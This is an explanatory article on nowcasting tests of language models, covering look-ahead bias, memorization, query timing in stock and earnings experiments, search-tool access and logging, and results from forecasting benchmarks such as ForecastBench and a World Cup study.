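# Nowcasting tests of language models: timing, search access and what they guarantee

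## What a nowcasting test is and what it has to guarantee

A nowcasting test measures how well a language model predicts. A researcher asks the model about an outcome that nobody yet knows, usually lets it search the web before answering, stores the answer, and scores it once the outcome is known. Asking about past outcomes is easier, but the model may have already seen them, because its training text includes many published results. A model asked in 2026 to "predict" inflation for 2025 may just reproduce the published figure, so a good score would not be evidence that it can predict.

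Telling the model to ignore what it has read does not solve this. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a series of pretend dates starting in January 2019 and asked it to forecast US consumer price inflation from each one, using nothing published later. When the pretend date was May 2021, 17.5% of the model's forecasts for May 2022 were 8.6%. The actual figure was 8.53%, and inflation had not gone above 5% in the ten years before May 2021. The paper calls this potential leakage, though it is hard to see where else the number could have come from.

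Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, ran a blunter version. They told GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US growth in a given quarter exceeded 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before this pretend cutoff and 98.0% of the time for quarters after it. For quarters after its training data actually ended, in October 2023, it was right 40% of the time, though there were necessarily few of these quarters to test.

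Memory of this kind is uneven. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, without search access, reproduced US inflation and unemployment for 1990 to 2019 precisely but missed most of the short swings in GDP growth. Memory is also harder to measure than the examples above suggest. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked whether growth in that quarter was above 2%. A model whose training text stopped in 2011 still scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, where 0.5 is guesswork, apparently because some eras sound more prosperous than others. Six of the seven modern models did better than a comparison reader that could not have known the answers, so they do remember. But when the models read Federal Reserve documents to help estimate current GDP growth, any advantage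 from memory was a few percent of the forecast error, and the data could not have revealed an advantage smaller than about 9 to 13 percent. A researcher can therefore know that a model remembers without knowing how much of its score to subtract, which is a good reason to prefer a test in which there is nothing to remember.

### Where the word comes from

"Nowcasting" began in meteorology as a name for forecasts of the next few hours. In economics, a nowcast is an estimate of a figure for the current or just-ended period, made before the official release. Statistical offices publish GDP and similar figures weeks or months after the period they describe, and central banks have to decide on interest rates in the meantime.

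Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2008), in *Nowcasting*, gave the practice a formal method. The 2007 manuscript of that article defines the nowcast as an expected value:

ŷ = E[ y | Ω, M ]

Here y is GDP growth in the current quarter, M is the statistical model, and Ω is the set of data available on a particular day. In their application Ω held about 200 monthly US series, which arrive in 35 releases a month. Some series run up to the current month and others stop a month or two earlier, so the data set has what they call a "jagged edge". Each release changes Ω, and the nowcast changes with it. The date of Ω matters for later uses of the word, because an estimate only counts as a nowcast relative to what people could know on that day.

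The most direct of the routes by which the term "nowcasting" reached language models was to keep the economists' task and replace the statistical model with a language model. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had four models with web search estimate sixteen US indicators every hour, starting in the last week of the month in question and stopping at the official release. As a check, it also let the models continue for five days after the release, and their estimates promptly jumped to the published value. The closing time of such a test matters so much because a model with a search engine will find the answer as soon as it is published.

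A looser usage comes from finance. Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, use "nowcasting" for a study in which a model with live search rated stocks before the next day's trading. A traditional economist would call that a forecast, since the return lies in the future and is not merely unpublished. Chen and Pu kept the older term's timing by asking the question "at the current edge of time". In this wider sense, a nowcasting test is any test in which a model predicts a still unknown outcome using only information available when it answers, and the answer is stored before the outcome is known.

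### Terms

Look-ahead bias is the error of overrating a predictor because information from after the prediction date reached it. A leak is any route by which such information influences a prediction or its score. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leaks through the material a model receives, such as a web page updated after the event, from leaks through the model's parameters, which come from training. A leak can also affect the score without reaching the model, as when a researcher decides which questions to count after seeing the results.

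A backtest is a test on past events in which the researcher tells or forces the model to use only information from before a chosen date. The inflation and growth experiments above were backtests. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call live testing the "gold standard" but say people avoid it because the results can take months or years to arrive, while a backtest gives them at once.

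A model's training cutoff is the date when its training data ends, according to its developer. Developers don't always give a single date. For GPT-4 Turbo, Alam and colleagues found both April 2023 and December 2023 in OpenAI's own material.

The prediction time is the moment when the model received the last piece of information used in its answer. If a model receives a question at 9:00 and reads its last web page at 9:12, the prediction time is 9:12. The outcome window runs from the first observable part of the outcome to its official announcement. For US consumer prices in March, it starts with the first prices of the month and ends when the official figure is released in April.

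For yes-or-no questions researchers commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability p and what happened, o (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives one event a probability of 0.8 and another 0.3, and both happen. The squared differences are 0.04 and 0.49, and the score is their average, 0.265. That is slightly worse than answering 0.5 to everything, which always scores 0.25. If the model had read about the second event and answered 0.99 instead of 0.3, its score would drop to 0.020, so one leaked answer out of two would make a useless forecaster look very accurate.

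### The guarantee

The case for nowcasting tests rests on a simple argument, and writing it out shows what it depends on. A model's prediction is a function of a few ingredients:

ŷ = f(θ, q, D, ε)

The weights θ are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds. The prompt q includes the question and any standing instructions that the provider adds to it. D stands for the pages the model retrieved, and ε for the random draws that most models use to choose words. The prediction time is t, and I is everything that anyone could have known at t. If the weights, the prompt and the pages were all final by t, the prediction depends only on I and chance. Xu and colleagues state this as a condition on any admissible forecast. So given I, the prediction is statistically independent of the outcome, and any correlation between the two must come from what was already knowable at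 t.

If t also comes before the outcome window opens, then I contains no information that the outcome produced. It may well contain strong evidence about the outcome, such as polls before an election or a storm already on the radar, but forecasters are supposed to use that evidence. Economic nowcasts fall in between, because part of the month has already happened when the model answers and some of the underlying prices are already available.

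Lopez-Lira and colleagues define look-ahead bias in a way that shows why a live test is much stronger than a repaired backtest. They compare the actual model, with weights θ, to a hypothetical model trained the same way but only on data up to time t. There is look-ahead bias if the two answer the same question differently. In a backtest nobody can observe the hypothetical model, so every good forecast could come from either skill or memory, and no amount of output from the actual model can show which. In a live test the two models are the same, because no text from after t exists yet for the actual model to have been trained on.

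Researchers who only have past data can look for signs that a model remembers the outcomes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a diagnostic that checks whether a model's signals predict better specifically when the model is likely to recall the direction of the outcome. The diagnostic is inexpensive to run and needs no access to the training data. But Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that evidence of memorization gives only a lower bound, since a different prompt might reveal more. A clean result is therefore a weaker guarantee than a test whose timing makes it impossible for the model to remember the outcome.

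The argument needs six things to be true.

1. The weights are older than the outcome. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, show that a researcher can secure this by taking a model with published, fixed weights and testing it only on documents that appeared later. They rule out closed models such as GPT and Claude for this purpose, because their providers may go on training them. A live test is more forgiving, since even a closed model cannot have trained on something that has not happened. The difficulty comes back if anyone puts the question to the model again afterwards.

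2. The model reads its pages live. A search that someone runs later, with a filter for old dates, does not return the web as it stood at t.

3. Somebody wrote the question beforehand. Hindsight in the choice of questions can give away answers even to a model with clean weights and no search. Paleka and colleagues take a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and imagine a researcher putting it to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026. A model that knows the year, and knows that the question has an answer, can work out that the answer is no.

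4. The outcome is still open, and nobody has let it slip. A statistics office knows its figure before it publishes, and a company knows its earnings. An outcome can be officially unknown and already be sitting in somebody's inbox, or on a badly protected web page.

5. The record stays as it was. Nobody edits a stored answer, changes its date or quietly drops the predictions that went wrong.

6. The scoring rules are fixed in advance. These cover which questions count, which measure of error applies and which version of the official figure is the right answer. Arunkumar and colleagues scored against the first published estimate of each quarter, while Alam and colleagues used inflation data as they stood in August 2025. Either choice is defensible. Making it after seeing which one flatters the model is not.

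The first four guarantees protect the prediction, and the last two protect the score. Running a test live more or less ensures that the model's weights don't contain the outcome, and that the pages it retrieves don't either if the search is also live. The other four guarantees depend on how carefully people run the test.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A test that meets all these conditions supports the claim that its results are free of look-ahead bias. Chen and Pu claim that their own design achieves this "by construction". The absence of look-ahead bias does not imply that the results are evidence of skill or that somebody else could reproduce them, though these claims are often made alongside it.

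The inflation study also included a live test. From May 2024 to June 2025, Alam and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo every hour for inflation in the current month and the next twelve, with no web access and no way for the answers to be in its training. The model forecast poorly. For the current month, its squared error was 7.3 times that of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's nowcast, compared with 2.2 times in the backtest on months before the training cutoff. The model's raw error was lower in the live period because inflation had calmed down, so without the Cleveland figures, its live forecasts would have looked better than its backtested ones.

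High accuracy is also inconclusive by itself. Crane and colleagues note that it is not strong evidence of look-ahead bias, because a capable model ought to beat some other forecasts. It is not strong evidence of skill either without a comparison to a simple rule. In a backtest by Ludwig and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the US House 91.2% of the time, from the bill's description alone. Only 7.4% of the bills passed, so answering "no" every time would have been right 92.6% of the time. The better evidence of memory in that study is that GPT-4o completed 344 bill descriptions word for word when shown half of each.

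A nowcasting test cannot be reproduced once the outcome is known, because it depends on nobody knowing the outcome when the model answers. Chen and Pu say that their data can never be re-created. Other researchers can check the stored answers and recompute the scores, but if they put the same question to the same model a month later, they are running a backtest. The model may also have changed. Ludwig and colleagues cite work in which identical prompts to GPT-4o gave results that changed from month to month, although OpenAI had announced no change to the model.

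## Timing: putting the prediction before the outcome

A live test keeps its guarantee only if each answer is complete before the outcome window opens. This is easy to arrange for an election months away, but much harder for share prices, which react to news within minutes and also move outside official trading hours. Researchers who test models on shares therefore need a strict timetable.

### A thousand stocks a night

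Chen and Pu ran their test on the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 of the largest US companies that covers roughly 93% of the value of the US stock market. From April 2025 to January 2026 they put the same prompt about each company to the chat website of a leading American model, with search switched on. They don't name the model and always used its latest version, so the record may mix several models. One round of the test, starting on a Monday, goes like this:

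1. The market closes at 4 pm New York time on Monday. The queries start after that.
2. For each company, the model looks up the last closing price, summarises recent news and scores the stock from −5 (strong sell) to +5 (strong buy). It gives one score for the next day and five more for periods of up to a year. Asking for the closing price is a check that the model has found the right data.
3. The queries finish before the market opens at 9:30 am on Tuesday.
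4. Chen and Pu rank the companies by their one-day scores and suppose that an investor buys the top 20 at Tuesday's opening price, with more money in the larger companies.
5. The investor sells at Wednesday's opening price and buys the next top 20.

They therefore measure returns from open to open:

return = (Wednesday's opening price − Tuesday's opening price) / Tuesday's opening price

Over the nine months, the top-20 portfolio gained about 50%, compared with 26% for the index. Some of that gap could come from holding a type of stock that did well, so Chen and Pu also estimated alpha, the average return after allowing for market movements and five other known patterns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. They report an alpha of 0.184% a day with a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 2.46. That is above the usual threshold of about 2, but that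 threshold is lenient for such a short record.

The regression tables in the same draft give a larger alpha, 0.334% with a t-statistic of 2.96. The draft is preliminary and Chen and Pu keep updating their results, so the text and tables may be based on different versions of the data. Both alphas are positive, but they differ by almost a factor of two, in addition to the statistical uncertainty in each estimate.

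Any skill the model had was confined to the top of its ranking. In the text, alpha falls to 0.118% a day for the top 100 stocks. For the bottom 20, the tables give an alpha of −0.129% with a t-statistic of −1.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In an appendix, Chen and Pu conclude that the model can flag short-term losers, because the bottom 20 ended the period near their starting value while the index rose. But those stocks behaved much like recent losers in general, and their alpha is not significant once the regression accounts for that. Chen and Pu suggest, but don't test, that the model does better with winners because good news is clear and consistent online, while companies and social media make bad news less clear.

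The model's failure to identify the stocks that would fall is mildly reassuring about the timing. If it had been seeing price moves that counted towards its score, it should have identified falling stocks about as easily as rising ones.

Chen and Pu also checked whether the model gives the same score when asked again. They asked about each of 30 stocks roughly 350 times, over several dates. When they split the answers for the same stock and date into two random halves, the averages of the halves had a correlation of 0.942, and they conclude that the randomness in the model's answers is negligible. But the trading test uses one answer per stock per night, and those single answers had a correlation of only 0.629 with the repeated-query averages.

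The two figures are compatible, because averaging hides noise. If two single answers to the same question have a correlation of r, then two averages of k answers each have a correlation of

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.4 and k = 25, this comes to 0.94. The expected correlation between one answer and a long-run average is the square root of r, or 0.63. So a model whose single answers correlate with each other at about 0.4 would produce both results. This calculation is rough, because it treats every difference between answers as random and because the 0.629 is a rank correlation. Still, it suggests that a second run on the same night would have picked a noticeably different top 20. This noise doesn't leak information about the outcome, but it makes any one night's portfolio partly a matter of luck.

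### Why the return starts at the open

The whole result depends on the choice of open-to-open returns. Suppose a share closes at 100 on Monday. At 7 am on Tuesday the company announces a large contract, and early trading takes the price to 106. The share opens at 106 at 9:30 and at 106.5 on Wednesday.

- From Monday's close to Wednesday's open, the gain is (106.5 − 100) / 100 = 6.5%.
- From Tuesday's open to Wednesday's open, the gain is (106.5 − 106) / 106 = 0.47%.

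A model that gets the question at 8 am on Tuesday can find both the announcement and the price of 106 online, and will probably give the stock a high score. A researcher who measures the return from Monday's close will then credit the model with predicting a 6.5% gain. But 6 of those points were already public when the model answered, and nobody could have earned them by acting on the answer at the open. Across a thousand stocks, a model that only looked up early prices and ranked the biggest risers first would appear to be very good at predicting returns.

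The open-to-open return that Chen and Pu use removes the problem because all of it comes after the last permitted query. But it also doesn't measure any skill at predicting overnight news. If the model had answered at 5 pm on Monday and correctly predicted the contract, it would get no credit for the 6 points either.

A researcher who wants to measure that skill has to make the prediction earlier instead. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, did so for company earnings announcements, mostly by replaying past news rather than testing live. If a company reports at 7 am on Thursday, a trading model that decides at Wednesday's close and buys at the next open buys at 9:30 on Thursday, after the price has reacted. Wang therefore had the models decide at Tuesday's close, buy at Wednesday's open and sell at Thursday's close. The models missed a day of news, but the stocks moved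 only −0.05% relative to the market that day, on average.

### Early and late answers

The gap between Monday's close and Tuesday's open is 17.5 hours, and a weekend gap is 65.5 hours. Asking about 1,000 companies one at a time would leave about a minute for each on a weeknight. If the queries are spread over much of the gap, the model answers some questions with many more hours of news than others.

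Suppose two companies both announce excellent results at 7 am. The model scored the first at 6 pm the evening before and gave it a 1. It scores the second at 8 am, after reading the results, and gives it a 4, so only the second makes the top 20. The two scores are ranked as if they were comparable, even though they partly depend on when the model scored each company. This is not look-ahead bias, because both scores came before the market opened, and the return is measured from the open.

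How much this matters depends on the order of the queries. If the researcher always works through the companies alphabetically, the same companies are scored with the latest news every night. A random order turns that bias into noise, and running the queries in parallel over a short period removes most of it. Chen and Pu's data could show how large the effect is, because the model also scores the Russell 1000 itself in every query. They have 136,561 one-day scores for the index, or hundreds of answers a night to the same question. Sorting one night's answers by time would show whether the index score drifts as news arrives. Subtracting the index score from each stock's score would correct for market-wide drift, but not for news about one company.

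The same unfairness affects comparisons between models. If one model runs at 8 am and another at 5 pm the same day, the later one could win just by reading more news. ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, limits this advantage by releasing its questions at 0:00 UTC and requiring every team to submit answers by 23:59 UTC the same day. Karger, Chen and colleagues explained in *ForecastBench* (2024) that the short window also leaves teams less time to game the benchmark, and that they made the question set large enough that answering it by hand in a day would be impractical.

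The timetable has stayed the same since the benchmark opened to public entries. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds give the same opening time in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, with a deadline of 23:59:59 UTC and a new round every two weeks. The question set has shrunk from 1,000 to 500. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from data series such as share prices and conflict records. In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, still described the benchmark as sampling new rounds.

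A team that submits at 23:00 can still have almost a day's more news than one that submits at 0:30. This is a small advantage on the questions based on data series, because in the original design the earliest outcome date was seven days after the deadline. Chen and Pu's collection window, by contrast, is nearly as long as the one-day return it precedes. ForecastBench's market questions don't have the seven-day gap. An event can happen on the submission day, and a late entry could then report it rather than predict it, unless the organisers discard the question.

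Comparisons with people are less even. The organisers draw the questions ten days before the deadline to allow time for the human surveys (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025, in a presentation also titled *ForecastBench*). The models answer on the last day, so a person who answered early in the survey could be working with information more than a week older. Superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) still did better in the first published comparison, with a Brier score of 0.096 against 0.122 for the best model of 2024, even though the timetable favoured the models.

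### When the outcome unfolds as the model reads

For some questions, there is no clear gap between the answer and the outcome. In *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, Koijen and Levy (2026) tested in real time how well models explain the response of share prices to earnings announcements. Companies usually follow an announcement with a conference call, often about an hour long, in which executives discuss the results and take questions. Koijen and Levy gave the models the transcript of the call, or a summary about 28 times shorter, and asked for the market's reaction over a period such as one day around the announcement. According to Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*, the test covered three leading models and announcements from late 2025. LeCompte, in *Explaining Earnings Announcement Stock Returns Using LLMs*, puts the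 number of announcements at 1,849.

A full transcript can't exist until the call is over, and by then the price has usually started to move. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does "Post-Call" Begin?*, measured how much of the outcome this affects. In one of their cases, Microsoft's call on 27 July 2021 was due to start at 5 pm and ended at about 6 pm. Microsoft's shares fell by 0.984% from the close on the day before the call to the close on the day after it. The first regular trading price in their data after the call ended is from 9:35 the next morning. By then 0.562 percentage points of the fall had already happened, so more than half of the measured reaction came before anyone could have traded on the full transcript in regular hours.

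They repeated the exercise for 552 calls by 24 large US companies, always ending at the same closing price but starting from different ones. Moving the start from the previous day's close to the first price after the call began changed the sign of the return for 32.1% of calls. The time between those two prices includes ordinary trading before the news as well as the response to it. Moving the start again, to 15 minutes after the estimated end of the call, changed the sign for 9.4% of calls and put 28.3% of them in a different fifth of the ranking. They estimated the end times from audio recordings and assumed the 15-minute delay, but other delays between zero and two hours still changed the sign for 6.5% to 15.0% of calls.

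Timing alone can't guarantee the result of Koijen and Levy's test, because a model with a search engine could look up the share price after the call and report the reaction instead of predicting it. The test also has to restrict what the model reads. According to their abstract, the systems use only information available at announcement time, including the text of the announcement. In their slides, Koijen and Levy describe the input as the transcript or its summary, and list other companies' calls and the company's own history as material to add later. The models therefore seem to have worked from a single call, with no access to prices. Running the test live still matters because it ensures that the outcome was not in the models' training data.

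Even a restricted input needs checking, because an analyst on the call might mention that the shares are down 8% in evening trading, which would put part of the answer in the transcript. Enforcement also gets harder when other people take part. Koijen and Levy have opened the benchmark as a public competition, with more than 200 people signed up and over 40 active entries by July 2026. If entrants run their own systems after the price has begun to move, the organisers need a way to check that those systems didn't look up the price.

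The results are given as R², the share of the variation in returns that the predictions explain. The standard tool is the earnings surprise, the difference between a company's reported earnings and what analysts expected. It explains about 8% of the variation according to Koijen and Levy, or about 5% according to Chicago Booth. Combining it with the models' readings of full transcripts gave 11 to 16%, and the summaries gave 11 to 15%.

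Koijen and Levy then tried two methods of improving the instructions automatically. The first rewrites the prompt by trial and error. It cut the squared error by about 30% in training, mainly by correcting overly optimistic predictions after good results, but barely increased the share of variation explained. The second builds a rulebook from past successes and mistakes, and it raised the R² of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to about 17 to 19%. Such a rulebook must draw only on returns that were complete before the next prediction, which requires care during an earnings season, when hundreds of companies report within days of each other.

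These figures measure how well a model understands news that is already out, which is a different ability from forecasting. Koijen and Levy make this clear by describing their result as explaining returns. The models in Wang's test had to decide before the news and did much worse. Across 598 announcements, none of the five models did better than buying every stock before its announcement. The two tests differ in many other ways, but the contrast is what one would expect if the 17 to 19% came from reading the call well and not from predicting the news.

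### How the order breaks

A sound timetable can still fail on individual questions, probably most often because a query runs late or is repeated. If a query fails at 9:20 am and the software tries again at 9:40, the second answer can draw on ten minutes of trading that count towards the outcome, yet it is in the same file as the others and has the same date. The same problem arises if a query starts at 9:28 and the model reads its last page at 9:33, because the prediction time is then 9:33. The researcher should discard such answers or pair them with a return that starts later.

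Discarding answers leaves gaps, and the rule for filling them affects the score. When a technical interruption left Chen and Pu without new scores, they kept the previous day's portfolio. This is safe because an old answer can't contain newer information, but the returns for those days reflect stale predictions. Under the original ForecastBench rules, Karger and colleagues assigned a probability of 0.5 to each missing answer on a data question. For missing answers on market questions, they used the crowd's forecast on the due date, which they admit some may find too generous. They add that the rule didn't affect the best models, which answered every question.

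Time zones cause errors that are easier to miss. The US market opens at 9:30 pm in Beijing in summer and at 10:30 pm in winter, because the United States changes its clocks and China doesn't. A script in Beijing that finishes at 10 pm every night therefore finishes half an hour before the market opens in winter and half an hour after it opens in summer. ForecastBench avoids clock changes by using UTC throughout, but its deadline falls at 6:59 or 7:59 pm in New York, well after the stock market has closed. A question about that day's closing price wouldn't test prediction, because the price would already be public by the deadline, even though both have the same date.

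Dates without times are risky for the same reason. The first day of the market's reaction is the same day if a company reports before the market opens, but the next trading day if it reports after the close. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring this difference, using stored predictions of how much share prices would fluctuate after 1,710 earnings calls. For the 1,191 calls where the company had reported before the market opened, they started the outcome window one trading day late. The squared error over three days rose by 18 to 21%, although the predictions were the same. The ranking of the four prediction methods didn't change, so a mistake like this can go unnoticed in a benchmark for a long time.

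If an announcement is postponed, the prediction still comes before the outcome, but it covers a longer period than the researcher intended. An early announcement is a worse problem. If a company due to report on Thursday reports on Tuesday evening, every answer from Wednesday comes after the news, and a model with search will find it, just as the hourly estimates in Zhao and colleagues' test jumped to the official figure once it was published. The researcher therefore has to look up the actual release time afterwards and use it to set the cut-off for each question. Those times can be hard to get. Ma and colleagues found a usable start time for only 755 of 2,094 earnings calls, and Wang left 92 announcements out of the main sample because their headlines appeared during trading hours and some may not have been the actual reports.

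## Search access: what the model can read and whether it reads it

A strict timetable sets the latest time at which information can enter a prediction. What the model has read by then depends on its search tool and on whether the model uses it. The pages a model retrieves through live search cannot contain later information, but they can still be incomplete, out of date or wrong.

### From question to answer

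A search-enabled query usually involves several systems, which take turns:

1. The model decides whether to search. If it does, it writes one or more short queries.
2. A search service looks the queries up in its index, a catalogue of pages that its crawler (a program that visits websites automatically) collected earlier. It returns a ranked list, usually with a title, an address and a short extract for each page.
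3. The model works from the extracts or asks for full pages. The tool fetches those from the website itself or from a stored copy.
4. The text goes into the model's input, and the model either searches again or writes its answer.

Xu and colleagues write the search loop as a ~ π(· | s). The model draws its next action a from a distribution π that depends on s, which contains the question and everything retrieved so far. A small difference in the first list of results can therefore change the rest of the search.

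Suppose a company announces a product recall on its own website at 8:00, and a model is asked about the company at 8:30. If the search engine's crawler last visited the site at 7:00, searches won't find the announcement. If the announcement is indexed but ranks below older articles, the model may never see it. A newspaper that covers the recall may have a paywall or block AI tools, so the search tool gets only the first paragraph or nothing. The worst case is probably a stored copy of the company's news page from the day before, because the model may take it as evidence that nothing has happened.

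These failures make predictions less informed but don't cause look-ahead bias. The effect is uneven because crawlers visit big news sites far more often than a small company's website. Every model in *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test of how well models find recent news, made more searches than page visits on average, which suggests that models tend to rely on extracts when they can. An extract may leave out the date or the sentence that corrects the headline.

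The delays also differ between tools. In 2025 a team led from ByteDance asked four research agents for the current score in esports matches. The team waited ten minutes after each game so that the score was already on major Chinese and English websites. OpenAI's o3 agent did best, while the agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B consistently failed to find the latest score. The test had only five cases, and the systems are now old. But the results differed even though all four agents had access to the same public web, so "the information available at 9:20" can mean different things for different tools.

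Models also misread what they find. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting site that runs tournaments for bots, reports that entrants often describe bots mistaking an open question for one that already has an answer. The bot then submits a forecast close to 0% or 100%.

### What search added at the World Cup

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test that isolates the effect of search access. Before each of the 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup, seven models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win after 90 minutes plus stoppage time. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, xAI's Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max and Mistral Large 2512.

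Each model answered at three times: when the tournament stage opened, 24 hours before kickoff and 2 hours before kickoff. Each time, it answered with and without search, and with two versions of the prompt that differed in whether the scoreline or the probabilities had to be given first. That makes 104 × 7 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 8,736 forecasts. The prompt gave only basic facts such as the teams, the venue and the kickoff time, so any statistics or team news had to come from the model's memory or from the web.

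With three possible results, the Brier score for a match adds up three squared differences:

Brier score = (p_home − o_home)² + (p_draw − o_draw)² + (p_away − o_away)²

If a model gives a home win a probability of 0.5 and the other two results 0.3 and 0.2, and the home team wins, the score is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The scale runs from 0 to 2, and a model that gives each result a probability of one third scores 0.667.

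At 24 hours before kickoff, the average was 0.535 without search and 0.512 with it, a 4.3% reduction. The difference was 0.0228, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0044 to 0.0403. To test whether chance could explain it, Schröder and colleagues took one difference per match, flipped the signs at random 10,000 times and counted how often the average was at least as large as the observed one. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value was 0.045, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

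The gain was also uneven across stages. It was 0.0611 in the round of 32 and averaged about 0.016 in the other 88 matches, so the round's 16 matches, about 15% of the tournament, accounted for about 41% of the total gain. No single match had much effect, since leaving out any one keeps the estimate between 0.0208 and 0.0253. From the round of 32 on, every team had played three group matches that only the models with search could know about, so those matches alone don't explain why that round stands out. Schröder and colleagues treat the results for single stages as secondary because the knockout rounds have so few matches.

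Forecasting closer to kickoff improved accuracy only slightly. With search, the Brier score improved by 0.0054 between the opening of the stage and the day before the match, and by another 0.0021 in the last day. Most of the useful information the models found on the web must therefore have been online well before the match. Official line-ups are probably the most useful late news, but they usually come out about an hour before kickoff, after even the latest forecasts were made. A few hours' difference in query times matters much less in a test like this than in one on share prices.

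The models' explanations fit this picture. With search, they mentioned recent form 68 percentage points more often, betting odds 60 points more and injuries or line-ups 53 points more. The use of odds calls for some caution, because a model that finds them can copy the bookmakers' forecast.

Schröder and colleagues call information access a more important source of variation than the choice of model. The evidence for an effect of search is clearer, since none of the 21 pairwise comparisons between models was significant. But the gap between the best model (0.506) and the worst (0.546) was larger than the gain from search. The effect of search is easier to detect partly because it is averaged over all seven models. The order of the questions in the prompt made no measurable difference.

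Search didn't prevent shared mistakes either. Before the tournament, the models also answered 15 longer-range questions, each in 28 combinations of model, search access and prompt. All 28 answers predicted that Portugal would win Group K, but Colombia won it. On the question of who would be world champion, 18 answers picked France and five picked Spain, which won.

Football may understate the value of search, because models already learn in training which teams are strong, and luck decides many matches. Metaculus cites a live test of another system in which removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. In *TimeSeek*, Shastri, Mostafa and Lee collected 15,000 forecasts from ten models on 150 prediction markets, at five points in each market's life. Search improved every model's average score, but made scores worse in 12% of the combinations of model and time point. If any of those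 searches ran after a market had closed, leaked outcomes could explain part of the average gain, but they would hardly explain why search sometimes made scores worse.

### Permission and use

When search was enabled, the World Cup prompts included an instruction to retrieve current information before forecasting. Schröder and colleagues observed a search in only 84.5% of these forecasts, with rates ranging from 48.4% to 100% across models. About 680 of the 4,368 forecasts with search enabled therefore have no observed search, although a few searches could have gone unrecorded.

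The comparison between 0.535 and 0.512 is thus a comparison between models that had permission to search and models that didn't. If permission has no effect on a model that doesn't use it, the gain per forecast that actually involved a search is

0.0228 / 0.845 ≈ 0.027

The assumption may not hold exactly, because an instruction to look for current information could change the answer even if the model doesn't search. Comparing only the forecasts that involved a search would be a worse main analysis, because the models chose when to search and may have skipped it for matches that looked easy. Schröder and colleagues use that comparison only as a secondary check.

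Giving models permission to search also makes differences between them hard to interpret. Access to search improved GPT-5.5's score by 0.0349 and left Qwen's roughly unchanged. It's impossible to tell from the scores alone whether a model with no gain ignored the tool, searched badly, or found good pages and didn't use them.

"Search enabled" means only that a model was allowed to search. To establish what information a prediction used, a researcher has to store the model's queries, the search results and the text of each page it opened, all with timestamps. The timestamps are necessary because nobody can tell from the answer alone when the prediction was made. Recording failed searches also helps researchers tell whether the model misjudged the news or never retrieved it.

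Studies can keep the text that search adds to a model's input, because it takes little storage. Search added about 22,300 tokens (word fragments) to the average World Cup forecast, at an extra cost of $0.11. All the forecasts with search enabled added about 97 million tokens, or very roughly 400 megabytes of text. Schröder and colleagues saved the exact prompt, raw response, observed tool use, and scheduled and actual times for each request. Their records show that models sometimes consulted archives of scientific papers to predict football matches.

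Publishing such a log is harder than keeping it. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026), a comparison of search services for AI agents, released its code and derived results but omitted the raw search responses and page texts because of the providers' policies and other people's copyright. Anyone can rerun the code, but the services change over time and may return different evidence. Readers may therefore be unable to check what a study's models read. Some studies also don't describe the set-up. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers that found substantial gaps, including missing descriptions of the software around the model.

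A log also can't show which page affected the model's answer. Xu and colleagues warn that a coherent record of steps may end in a conclusion that the steps don't support. This matters less for look-ahead bias, because a complete list of everything that could have influenced the answer is enough to rule out later information, but such a list isn't enough to support claims about how the model reasoned.

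### Whether the search provider matters

Metaculus has tested whether changing the search service makes forecasts better or worse. In its spring 2026 tournament, described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, eleven of its own bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and the same prompt, but different research set-ups. One bot did no research. The other ten gave the model a summary of the news, which the prompt described as the work of a research assistant. Metaculus' bots generally make five forecasts per question and submit a combination of them. The tournament had 297 scored questions.

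Metaculus scores each bot relative to the others on the same question, so 0 is average. On a yes-or-no question, a one-point lead means assigning about 1% more probability to what happened, such as 50.5% instead of 50%. The highest-scoring set-up used Sonar Pro, from the search company Perplexity, and averaged 3.47 points, with a 95% interval from −2.04 to 8.99. AskNews, a news search service, came next with 3.23 points and an interval from −0.29 to 6.76. Metaculus concludes that no provider is clearly better than another.

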